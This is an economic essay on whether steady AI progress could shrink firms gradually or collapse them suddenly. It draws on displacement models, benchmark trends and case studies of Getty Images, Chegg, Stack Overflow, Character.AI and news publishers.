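Like Blockbuster, the translation agency has a thin margin and cheaper rivals, and it has no equivalent of newspaper subscribers to fall back on. But most of its costs are staff rather than leases, so it can shrink in smaller steps than Blockbuster could, if its owners accept early enough that the clients are not coming back.

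## How steady progress in AI could replace whole companies at once

If a translation agency uses AI to replace its own editors, it can dismiss them one at a time, so steady progress in AI would probably shrink the agency steadily. But if its clients can switch to a rival that does nearly all its work with AI, the agency may keep every editor until the rival becomes cheaper, and then lose them all within months. AI could be improving at the same steady rate in both cases.

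### How steadily AI is improving

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways AI might improve. In a "crashing wave", it quickly goes from failing at nearly every task of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", it gets a little better at short and long tasks together.

The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, took 6,648 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. AI could plausibly save at least 10% of the time each task takes. Forty-one AI models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, attempted examples of these tasks, and people with experience in the job gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings. In mid-2024 the best models produced work that a manager would accept without edits on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter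 of 2025 the figure was above 70%.

The study found little sign of crashing waves. From a starting point of 60%, the success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found a much steeper drop on software and research tasks. A model that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at 43% of ten-hour tasks under the MIT slope, but only 25% under METR's.

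When every step of a task has to go right, the chance of success falls steeply as the task gets longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of 20-step projects. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. The MIT tasks probably contained few long chains of steps, because each came with all the necessary information in about 150 words and asked for an answer of at most 700 words. The models did not have to open files, question a client or manage a job over several days.

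Newer models have improved quickly on longer work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* tests AI on 240 real freelance projects that average about 25 hours of professional work each. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The best model matched the professional on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and on 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The odds of success (successes per failure) therefore rose more than sevenfold in nine months, compared with an increase of a little over half in 15 months in the MIT data.

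Results on other tests are mixed. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the best score on a set of workplace tasks rose steadily from 31.3% in early 2023 to 97.7% in mid-2026. On a harder test built from professional spreadsheets, *GDP.xlsx* (2026), the best model passed 38.3% of attempts, 28 points more than an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

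If the MIT trend continues, AI will do 88% to 97% of such text tasks acceptably by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow, though the 2026 results show little sign of a slowdown so far. They also stress that they measured what AI can do, not what companies use it for.

### Two routes from steady progress to job loss

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask in *Organizing Intelligence* what happens to jobs when AI improves smoothly and companies compete. In their model, a company can employ people, rent copies of an AI, or do both. Anyone can rent as many copies as they like at a fixed cost. People are limited in number and will not work for less than they could get elsewhere.

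Proposition 5 depends on whether people and AI produce more together or apart. For example, 100 people and 100 AI copies could all work in mixed companies, or the people could work in some companies and the AI in others.

Job loss is gradual if companies that mix people and AI produce more than companies that use only one. Mixed companies have this advantage when people and AI are good at different things. For example, an AI may draft contracts quickly, while a lawyer knows what the client will accept. The first lawyer adds a lot to a company full of AI, and the tenth adds much less. As the AI improves, the company needs fewer lawyers, and the human share of its workforce falls a little at a time, a process called within-firm displacement.

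Job loss can be sudden if all-human and all-AI companies produce more than mixed ones. One cause is a difference in how well people and AI coordinate. In the model, coordination determines how large a company can grow before it becomes unwieldy. If people coordinate well and AI copies badly, a human company that adds AI loses some of the advantage of its size. Later, copies of one AI could coordinate better than people because they can hand each other complete working files, and a person in the middle might only slow them down. In either case, no company gains by replacing its staff bit by bit. This leads to across-firm displacement, in which human companies carry on as they are until AI companies can produce more cheaply, and then close.

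Imas and colleagues give a numerical example of each route. In the first, the AI's skill at its tasks rises from 3 to about 3.3, and a mixed company gradually cuts its specialists from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a person). In the second, the AI's skills stay the same but its coordination score rises from 0.80. The company keeps all twelve specialists until the score reaches about 0.85, then employs none.

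In this model, "gradual" means that employment falls without a jump, but it can still fall quickly. The specialists in the first example lose all their work while the AI's skill improves by 10%. If that improvement took three months, their jobs would be gone by the end of it.

### An example of the sudden route

Suppose a copy of an AI rents for 10 a day, and people will not work for less than 10 a day. Suppose also that companies that mix people and AI do worse than companies that use only one or the other. Human companies make 12 units a day per worker. AI companies make 10 units a day per copy and already supply part of the market.

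AI companies compete with one another, so the price falls to their cost per unit, which is 10/10, or 1. At that price, a human company earns 12 a day per worker, and all of it goes to wages because companies compete for scarce workers. When the AI's output rises to 11 units, the price falls to 10/11, or about 0.91, and the human company can pay each worker only 10.91 a day.

| AI output per copy | Price per unit | Most a human company can pay | People employed |
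|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 1.000 | 12.00 | All |
| 10.5 | 0.952 | 11.43 | All |
| 11.0 | 0.909 | 10.91 | All |
| 11.5 | 0.870 | 10.43 | All |
| 12.0 | 0.833 | 10.00 | All, but only just |
| 12.1 | 0.826 | 9.92 | None |

The wage in each row is 10 × 12 / (AI output per copy). Since 12 / (AI output per copy) is the number of copies needed to replace one worker, a worker earns exactly what it would cost to rent a replacement. Restrepo (2025) similarly concludes that, in the long run, wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce human work.

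The AI can improve by 20% without displacing any workers, but a further 1% improvement displaces all of them. If AI output rises by 0.5 a year, every worker loses their job during the fifth year. The share of job losses that fall in the worst two years, which is the measure of abruptness used for past industries, is therefore 100%.

### Falling pay as an early sign

Wages in the example fall by a sixth before anyone loses a job. Alex Imas, one of the model's creators, wrote in November 2026 that AI will probably affect wages before employment. Another example in *Organizing Intelligence* has twelve specialists and two coordinators. When an AI as capable as the average person arrives, specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, but all fourteen keep working.

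Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate. But wages can fall well before full automation if companies automate faster than they invest in new capital.

How much warning people get depends on how far pay can fall. If people in the example would accept 8 a day, human companies would survive until the AI made 15 units, and wages would fall by a third before then. If they would accept no less than 11, the companies would close once the AI made more than 10.9 units.

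Real companies also rarely cut current employees' salaries. Suppose a human company pays each worker a fixed 11 and initially makes a profit of 1 per worker. It too starts losing money when the AI passes 10.9 units, but its workers' pay doesn't change before then. The warning would appear in the company's profit margin, and perhaps in the salaries it offers new recruits, so a planner who watched only average pay could miss it.

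A sudden drop in the cost of AI could remove the warning. If the rent fell from 10 to 8 while the AI still made 10 units, the most a human company could pay would fall from 12 to 9.6 in one step. Costs sometimes fall this fast. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of coding tasks at less than half the cost per task. The change was smaller for many buyers, because an earlier OpenAI model already cost about the same as Astra and scored only two points lower.

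Rising pay can be misleading too. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence*, companies grow as AI improves, which at first raises the pay of people who are good at coordinating. Their pay falls later, when the AI gets better at coordination.

### What the model leaves out

Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios are "not empirical forecasts". Their model leaves out debt, long contracts, regulators and loyal customers, as well as how long change takes. It works out which companies would exist at each level of AI ability, assuming that the industry has already reorganised, so a jump in the model could take years in practice.

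Some of these omissions make the model predict collapse too early. A client with a three-year contract or a legal duty to use a qualified person will not leave the moment AI becomes cheaper. Leaving out debt makes the model predict collapse too late. If the human company in the example owes interest of 0.5 a day per worker, it can no longer pay the minimum wage of 10 once the AI passes 11.4 units, rather than at 12.

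The collapse in Proposition 5 is sudden mainly because the proposition assumes that all workers are alike. Suppose instead that output per worker ranges evenly from 10 to 14 across human companies, because some have more skilled staff, and that AI output rises from 10 by 1 a year. A quarter of the companies then close each year for four years. If the range is only 11.9 to 12.1, they all close within about ten weeks of each other. The US steel industry, where the least productive old mills closed first, was closer to the first case.

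The speed of a collapse depends on how much human companies differ from one another, relative to how fast AI improves. Small agencies that sell similar work at similar prices probably differ less than steel mills did, although clients may value their specialities differently.

Hiring and dismissing people can also take time. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market where AI workers compete with people for the same openings and companies pay a cost to dismiss staff. With AI at 70% of the human wage, its share of employment climbs steadily to 34.5% and unemployment ends up 4.1 percentage points higher than without AI. Companies dismiss about 22 people in each run, and 94% of those dismissed find another job at some point. Banning dismissals reduces the loss of human jobs from about 12 to 5 but does not end it, since AI still wins some openings. Companies in this simulation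 fill each post with either a person or an AI, so the results are more relevant to displacement within companies than to rivals driving one another out of business.

For now, the evidence on AI teams suggests gradual displacement rather than sudden collapse. According to research that Imas and colleagues cite, doubling the number of AI copies working together raises their output by only about 40% to 60%. This probably understates their value, because a team also finishes sooner. A large all-AI company is therefore still hard to run, and under the model we would expect smaller companies in which people and AI work together.

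Freelancers are the main exception. A freelancer is in effect a one-person company with no team to coordinate. Imas and colleagues interpret the fall in jobs and earnings on freelance websites after chatbots arrived as across-firm displacement. But some work remained, and it was more complex, as one would expect if freelancers differ in skill and AI surpasses them one by one.

As AI copies get better at working together, an industry can shift from favoring companies that combine people and AI to favoring separate human and AI companies. In the model, unemployment could then rise slowly at first and jump later. The improvement that triggers the jump could be too small to show up on any benchmark.

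### How quickly new companies take customers

Even if AI-based companies are cheaper, they may need years to win an industry's customers. Scheiber (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Mass Layoffs Are Scary* that many experts expected new companies built around AI to take market share gradually. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, told him that widespread adoption would happen at new firms because small operations are easier to change. Andrew McAfee, also at MIT, compared AI with electricity. Factory owners spent the first few decades running the same machines in the same way on electric power, and the large gains came only when entrepreneurs designed new factories around it.

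In this view, jobs disappear across firms but slowly, a combination that does not follow from Proposition 5. Blockbuster's decline gives the view some support, since the company took five years to lose a third of its revenue to cheaper rivals.

Nilesh Jasani, founder of the investment company GenInnov, takes the opposite view in Asia Times. He thinks companies hesitate over AI only until a competitor uses it to undercut the market, which forces the rest to follow. He offers no data on how often this happens. His account is plausible in industries where prices are easy to compare, since a company that has not adopted AI can lose money after a fairly small fall in prices. Competition also increases automation in the layoff-trap model, where each company automates 52.5% of its tasks if it has one rival and 66.5% if it has nine.

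AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, because a company that rents AI by the job doesn't have to build a factory first. It still has to find clients, persuade them that its work is reliable, and learn how to organise itself around AI, which took factories decades to do with electricity.

Jasani also argues that companies can cut their own staff suddenly. In his example, a financial analyst keeps the job when AI can do 40% or 60% of the tasks, but at 75% the remaining work no longer justifies a salary, and the company restructures all at once. This is convincing for a company with one analyst. A company with ten can share out the remaining work, so it could manage with six analysts when AI does 40% of the tasks, four at 60% and three at 75%. Sudden cuts are therefore more likely where each person does work that colleagues cannot take over, like the agency's editor for a rare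 language.

Companies can also close quickly even if they lose customers slowly. If AI-based companies took 3 percentage points of the market each year, they would need more than 16 years to win half of it, but Company A, which is in debt, would lose its profit in the second year.

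## What AI has done to companies and jobs so far

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some companies have lost most of their customers to AI. But one of the best-known AI-exposed companies to go bankrupt had lost very little of its revenue.

### Getty Images

Getty Images licenses photographs and video to newspapers, advertisers and businesses. It looks vulnerable to AI, because anyone can now ask an image generator for a picture of an office meeting. On 21 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware, owing about $1.5 billion.

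Getty had already agreed a reorganisation with most of its lenders. *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware* (Schrader, 2026) reports that the Getty family and Koch Equity Development, an investment company, would own the business, and existing shareholders would get nothing. Holders of $270 million in unsecured notes would recover about 63% of what they lent. Getty expects the plan to remove more than $500 million of debt.

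The new owners would invest up to $533 million, according to Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026). EconoTimes' *Getty Images Files for Chapter 11 as Creditors Weigh Restructuring* (2026) reports that only part of that is new cash. About $100 million of the total is debt that the investors already hold and would swap for shares. Up to another $143 million is a bankruptcy loan that would also be converted into shares.

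Getty blamed three things in court. Former holders of its warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) had won judgments totaling more than $200 million with interest. Its $3.7 billion merger with its rival Shutterstock had fallen through in July because the British competition regulator would approve it only if Shutterstock sold its news and sport business. And Getty was paying about $239 million a year on debts it had arranged to carry only until the merger closed.

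The accounts for the second quarter, which Getty Images (2026) published in August, support this explanation. (Apart from interest, the 2025 figures below are worked out from the yearly changes that Getty reported.)

| $ million | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 235.0 | 229.1 |
| Adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation | 68.0 | 62.3 |
| The same, after capital spending | 51.8 | 48.4 |
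| Interest expense | 36.6 | 57.3 |
| Left after interest | 15.2 | −8.9 |

Getty went from a surplus of $15 million to a shortfall of $9 million, a change of about $24 million. Weaker business accounts for $3.4 million of that, and higher interest accounts for the rest. The $628 million Getty had borrowed for the merger earned some income until Getty repaid it in July, which offset a little of the interest. Getty also paid $110.9 million to warrant holders in April, partly with borrowed money, and had only $51.6 million in cash by the end of June.

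Stout's *Getty Images Chapter 11* describes AI as eroding the low end of the market, where buyers will accept a generic picture. That has hurt iStock, Getty's cheaper brand. Getty's revenue from creative images, the kind used in advertisements and on websites, fell by 2.6%, while revenue from news, sport and archive pictures rose by 9.2%, presumably because AI can't produce a true photograph of a real event.

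Subscription Insider reports that Getty's annual subscribers fell by about a quarter, but this overstates the loss to AI. Getty had stopped offering free trials in June 2025, cut back on marketing that brought in low-value customers, and was getting fewer visitors from search engines. It hasn't said how much each of these contributed. Getty told the court that the trends at iStock and among advertising agencies "are manageable and would not alone have necessitated" the filing. A company in bankruptcy has reason to reassure its customers, but the revenue figures support this claim. Even if creative revenue had not fallen, Getty would have had at most $3.4 million more in the quarter, which would not have covered the shortfall. This calculation could still understate AI's role if pressure on stock photography was one reason for attempting the merger.

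Getty also earns money from AI. It sells developers access to its pictures for training, and has deals to show those pictures in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

The court approved the bankruptcy loan on an interim basis on 23 October, and Getty drew $85 million the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Getty Images Discloses $143 Million Chapter 11 Loan After $85 Million Draw* (2026). A group of shareholders has since asked the judge to refuse final approval, arguing that the loan is designed to hand the company to the Getty and Koch families (Law360's *Getty Investors Say Ch. 11 Loan Locks In Insider Takeover*). Creditors had until 30 November to vote on the plan. Lenders with about 90% of the secured debt and holders of about 83% of the unsecured notes had promised to vote yes, so the shareholders are probably the main obstacle.

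Getty is still operating, and it told its contributors that royalties would arrive as usual. Its lenders have good reason to want it to stay open, because it has already paid for its archive and closing would waste it. Shutterstock is also still open. Shutterstock (2026) reported a loss of $155.9 million for the second quarter, but that included a $173.7 million write-down, an accounting charge it took because its value fell when the merger ended.

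### Chegg

Chegg is a much clearer case of AI taking customers. It sells students subscriptions to worked answers to homework and textbook questions, and chatbots give them something similar for free. Its revenue peaked at $776 million in 2021.

AI caused only part of Chegg's decline. Many students had signed up when the pandemic closed campuses, and when it became clear in November 2021 that this growth had ended, Chegg's shares lost about half their value in a single day. That was a year before ChatGPT's release. The shares again fell by almost half in May 2023, after the chief executive told investors that ChatGPT was reducing sign-ups.

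In October 2025 Chegg cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff. Fortune (2025) reports that the company blamed both students' use of AI and a sharp drop in visitors from Google. The drop is also partly due to AI, since Google now uses it to answer many questions at the top of the search page, and Chegg has sued Google over this. Chegg told investors that with fewer visitors it lost subscribers and sold less advertising.

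Chegg lost $17.5 million in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $77.7 million, according to Associated Press' *Chegg* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue had fallen to $46.5 million, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). That was two-thirds less than two years earlier, when revenue was about $135 million.

Almost any company with fixed costs ought to fail after that, yet Chegg is still open, because it cut its costs as fast as its sales fell. In the second quarter of 2026 its sales were 50.7% lower than a year before, but its operating loss had narrowed from 13.8% to 6.1% of sales (StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026)). That implies that its total operating costs fell from about $120 million to $55 million, or 54%. For each 1% of lost sales it shed about 1.07%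 of its costs, roughly three times the first-year rate that Anderson and colleagues measured for overhead. (One-off charges may distort the comparison, and Chegg expected the October cuts alone to cost $15 million to $19 million.)

Chegg could do this partly because its managers were sure that the customers had gone for good, and partly because it had little debt. By late 2025 it held more cash than it owed. Getty lost 2.5% of its sales and went to bankruptcy court, while Chegg lost most of its sales and didn't. Two companies can't prove a rule, but they support the view that debt affects when a company fails more than losing customers does.

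For Chegg's employees, there is less and less difference between the company surviving and closing. Chegg expects adjusted earnings of about $1 million on sales of about $39 million in the last quarter of 2026. It expects to keep 46% to 48% of those sales after the direct costs of its services. On those figures, a further 5% or 6% fall in sales would erase the earnings, and sales fell by 10% between the second and third quarters. The company needs to make more cuts or earn more from the language and job-skills courses that it hopes will replace homework help.

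### Stack Overflow

Programmers used to post roughly 100,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, a site where volunteers answer them. By the end of 2025 they were posting a few thousand a month. The number of questions fell faster than sales at any business discussed so far.

Some of that decline came before ChatGPT, and many users complained that moderators were too quick to close beginners' questions. To estimate how much was due to AI, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with forums on mathematics, a subject ChatGPT was then weak in. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites and forums.

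Stack Overflow did not close. Prosus, the Dutch technology investor that bought it for $1.8 billion in 2021, reported that Stack Overflow's revenue was about $115 million in the year to March 2025, up from about $98 million the year before. The company was still losing money, but much less than in 2023. People who ask questions on the site have never paid to use it. Stack Overflow earns its money from businesses that use its software to store their staff's knowledge and from AI developers that license its archive of answers.

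Stack Overflow cut its staff by 28% in October 2023, but it had roughly doubled in size during the hiring boom of the previous two years, so it is unclear how many of those jobs were lost to AI. Prosus almost certainly overpaid for the company, and the site's archive will lose value as its answers go out of date and few people write new ones. Still, a prediction that the company would close because its usage was falling would have been badly wrong.

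### Character.AI, an AI company that failed

AI companies can fail too. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters and act as companions, was once valued at $1 billion and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to court papers, the company spent a great deal running its product, earned little, and faced enormous legal bills after families and regulators accused it of harming young users. Character.AI told the court that the business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

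Chegg wrote its answers once and could sell them to any number of students, but Character.AI's chatbots use computing power every time someone sends them a message. Much of the cost therefore rises with use, and a company that charges users less than they cost to serve loses more money as it grows. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, and that the service would continue if the court approves the sale.

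The failure matters for existing companies because an AI rival can't sell below cost forever. Even so, a translation agency might lose its clients to such a rival and close before the rival raises its prices or goes bankrupt. But Character.AI sold entertainment and companionship, not work that people used to do for a wage, and Koebler's title is too broad a conclusion to draw from one firm. The price of renting AI has also kept falling, so the agency would be unwise to wait for cheap rivals to run out of money.

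### Jobs lost when workplaces close

Workplaces often close even when no industry is collapsing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks closures in its Business Employment Dynamics series, which compares each private workplace's payroll from one quarter to the next. In a typical recent quarter, workplaces that shrank or closed lost between seven and eight million jobs, about a fifth of them through closures. Closures therefore remove a little over 1% of private-sector jobs every quarter, and new workplaces normally replace those jobs.

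That fifth is only a rough guide to company failure. It includes jobs lost when a bank shuts one branch or a beach restaurant shuts for the winter, although neither business has failed. It also leaves out half the jobs lost when a company dismisses half its staff and closes a year later, because the first dismissals are recorded under shrinking workplaces.

If AI were causing industries to collapse, we would expect closures to rise in the industries most exposed to it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares job losses across 72 industries with different levels of exposure. Between the end of 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that existed before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, no faster than between 2019 and 2022, and new workplaces added more jobs than these lost. The loss was 14.7% in industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI than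 average and 12.5% in those one standard deviation less exposed. This difference could easily be chance, since the estimated difference per standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9.

The result combines job losses from shrinking and closing workplaces, so it can't show whether the balance between the two has changed. It is consistent with a modest rise in closures but not a very large one. Over those 13 quarters, closures at the normal rate would have removed about 14% of jobs. If exposed industries had suffered 25% more closures than usual, the extra loss would be about 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Twice as many closures would have added 14 points, which would be obvious in the data unless healthier companies in the same industries had cut far fewer jobs than usual.

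### Fewer hires

Most of the evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns people whom companies didn't hire. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. They attribute the gap to companies hiring less, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

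The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, while the fall of 700,000 is a count. Starting from April 2023 also makes the decline look worse, because that was soon after a boom in which many companies hired more office staff than they needed. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates or a correction after the boom.

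Layoffs attributed to AI are a small share of all US layoffs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on what companies announce, and Brookings, the Washington research institute, warns that managers have an incentive to overstate AI's role. Chief executives would rather say that AI has made a team unnecessary than admit that they hired too many people. But the count misses jobs that companies cut because of AI without saying so.

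The official unemployment rate was low in November 2026, at 4.0%, although payrolls fell by 6,000 and hiring had stalled, HRD America reported. Unemployment can be low even when many office jobs are missing, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a hospital or a shop is employed, and one who goes back to university isn't counted as looking for work. A low rate is much harder to reconcile with an industry collapse, in which thousands of people who had jobs start looking for new ones in the same month.

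The best evidence that AI itself is involved comes from young people's jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs, while older workers were much less affected. Revelio Labs, which tracks online job profiles, repeated the comparison. In its August 2026 figures, reported by Esposito and Zhang, the gap was 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages. This is the pattern we would expect if companies cut entry-level hiring first.

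Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job adverts in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which fits rising interest rates better than AI. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less among exposed workers than among others. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ruled out effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after employers adopted AI. Brookings reviewed most of these studies and judged the evidence inconclusive, which was fair for data from 2025. Interest rates explain the more recent figures less easily, since the Federal Reserve didn't raise them between 2023 and September 2026 and the gap for young workers was still wide in August 2026.

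Revelio Labs also found that companies that had adopted AI were adding staff faster than those that hadn't. This could be an early sign of across-firm displacement, with adopters taking customers from the rest. It could also just mean that growing companies have more money to spend on AI. The finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

### New companies since ChatGPT

Esposito and Zhang's main argument is that job figures may exaggerate the damage if AI destroys jobs before it creates them. An existing company can use AI to answer customers' emails next week, because it already has the customers. Somebody who uses AI to start a business still has to build a product, test it and find buyers before hiring anyone. Payroll statistics therefore record the losses years before the gains.

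They look for this pattern in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new US companies added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing ones lost nearly a million on balance. A company in its first year can only add jobs, so it matters more whether those first-year jobs last. About 80% of them remained after five years. By 1998, companies founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of all workers on payrolls.

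In industries more exposed to automation, job losses at existing companies came before any large job gains at newcomers. By 1982, existing companies in industries one standard deviation more exposed had lost jobs equal to an extra 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, while newcomers had gained less than 1%. By 1998, the extra loss was 9.4% and the extra gain 5.9%. The early loss is well established, but the margins of error for 1998 are larger than the estimates, so the later recovery may not have happened.

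New companies seem to be forming faster since ChatGPT. Esposito and Zhang cite research by Marchesi and Tang (2026), who estimate that the number of new firms rose by more than 10% in industries where AI can help most with starting a firm. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) put the increase at about 20% in industries more exposed to AI, and find that these industries also gained jobs overall. Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas at the Census Bureau found that applications from businesses planning to develop or use AI jumped in 2023.

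These companies haven't yet had a visible effect on payrolls. Up to early 2026, new workplaces in exposed industries created no more jobs than new workplaces elsewhere. Either the hiring is still to come, as Esposito and Zhang expect, or the new companies don't need many people. Bena and colleagues found that these companies start smaller than earlier ones did. A three-person firm using AI might take a translation agency's clients and force it to close, but never employ more than five people itself.

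In Esposito and Zhang's model, paid hours would fall by 4.6% at once if AI became 50% more efficient overnight, and would take about three years to recover. If the same gain were spread over seven years, which they consider closer to the actual pace of adoption, hours would fall by only 0.23%. They conclude that the employment data rule out a sudden shock of that size, though they accept that the data cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

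The model assumes that products leave the market at a fixed rate, however badly their makers are doing, and that no company has debts to refinance, so it can't rule out an industry collapse. Payroll statistics can miss losses as well as gains, because they give little warning of a closure. The record so far contains a few individual companies in trouble, most of them still operating, and a much larger number of office jobs that employers have left unfilled.

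## Which sectors combine exposure to AI with fixed costs and thin margins

Getty Images went bankrupt after losing very little revenue to AI, while Chegg lost most of its sales and is still open. Knowing what AI can do is therefore not enough to predict which companies will close. Answering six questions gives a better idea, and each requires different data.

| Question | Where to find the answer | What the data miss |
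|---|---|---|
| How much of the revenue can AI take? | Exposure indexes, tests of AI on the work, early falls in orders or visits | Whether customers will really switch |
| How much of the cost is fixed? | Company accounts, and how far costs fell when sales last fell | Which staff a company could do without |
| How thin is the margin? | Company accounts | Small private companies, which publish little |
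| How much debt falls due soon? | Notes to the accounts, which list repayments by year | Most private loans |
| How easily can customers leave? | Contract lengths, renewal rates, the share of sales from the largest clients | Customers who stay but buy less |
| Does law or licensing protect the seller? | Statutes and professional rules | Licensed rivals who use AI to undercut the rest |

Published rankings of jobs at risk from AI mostly provide evidence only about revenue, and that evidence is indirect. Bhaskar Chakravorti, who runs a research centre at Tufts University that built an index of 784 US occupations, puts the share of jobs at risk within five years at 55.2% for computer programmers and 30.8% for management analysts in *The prophet of the ‘Wired Belt’ says capitalism is finally eating itself* (2026). A programmer gets the same score whether their software company has no debt or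 has loans due in 2028.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) scores 22 industries on how much value AI could create in them, using factors such as how repetitive their work is and how much of it already produces usable data. Investment banking scores 10.39 and construction 4.26. Barr lowers the score where regulation restricts AI, by about a quarter for health care and a third for life sciences. Some of the inputs are Barr's own ratings, and a high score doesn't show whether companies in an industry will get richer or close.

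Exposure doesn't translate directly into harm for workers either. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, modelled four kinds of online freelancing, including writing and transcription, and estimated that AI would greatly change all four. The estimated harm to freelancers' livelihoods was lower, partly because AI also saves time on the unpaid tasks that fill much of their day. The 52 freelancers Latif surveyed in Nairobi did report more competition.

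### News publishers and search traffic

Many news websites earn money by showing adverts to people who arrive from Google, and they are losing visitors to Google's AI answers as Chegg did. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that US visits to top news sites fell by 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. This comparison exaggerates the fall because it starts in the month of a presidential election. Visits from AI tools don't replace the lost ones, according to Manafy (2026) in *DCN InContext*, a newsletter from the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next.

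*Reach plc share price slumps to 52-week low after Google traffic collapse* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Google visits to Reach, which owns the Mirror and many local titles in Britain and Ireland, fell by 55% in a year. Reach's digital revenue fell by 11.4%, or about 0.2% for each 1% of Google visits lost. Revenue may have fallen by less than Google visits because some visitors come straight to the site or through other channels, and because readers who arrive from a search are probably worth less to advertisers than regular ones.

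Reach (2026) reported revenue of £232.9 million for the first half of the year, down 9.0%. Digital sales were about a quarter of Reach's revenue in 2024. If they still are, falling digital sales account for less than a third of the drop, and most of the rest comes from the much older decline of print. Reach cut its operating costs by 10.3%, so its operating margin rose from about 17% to 18.5%. If it had cut nothing and revenue kept falling at 9% a year, its profit would be gone in a little over two years.

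Reach also has little debt, about 0.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It owes payments towards a pension deficit, which work like debt, but these should end in 2028. That gives the owners a good reason to keep the company running until then, even through some bad years.

So in September Reach proposed cutting about 160 editorial jobs and closing three local websites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*). The Irish Times' *Reach’s decision to close GalwayBeo and cut jobs an ‘act of self-sabotage’* (2026) puts the total across the group at about 220 jobs. Galway has lost a news site, but Reach is profitable, so these jobs count as within-firm displacement. Metro, a free British newspaper, is planning about 60 job cuts to get back to what it calls a sustainable footing (Tobitt, 2026, *Metro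 proposes to cut 60 jobs across print and online*).

Publishers without print sales or subscribers have less other income when web traffic falls. Business Insider's former chief executive said in 2025 that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic. The company cut 21% of its staff that May and announced a further cut of about 25% on 2 December 2026, according to *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). If nobody was hired between them, the two cuts alone would remove about 41% of the jobs in 19 months. Business Insider plans to launch a premium subscription early in 2027 and, from that year, to give its best-known journalists a share of what their sections earn. The revenue share would turn part of a fixed salary bill into a cost that falls with sales.

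Business Insider belongs to Axel Springer, a large German media group that can cover losses for a while. An independent website that depends as heavily on search but has only a handful of writers and no rich owner is much more likely to close, and it can do so within a few months of losing its visitors. Many such sites could close at around the same time, because they all depend on Google and a change to its search engine affects them all in the same week. Each site employs few people, though, so a wave of closures would be easier to see on the web than in employment figures.

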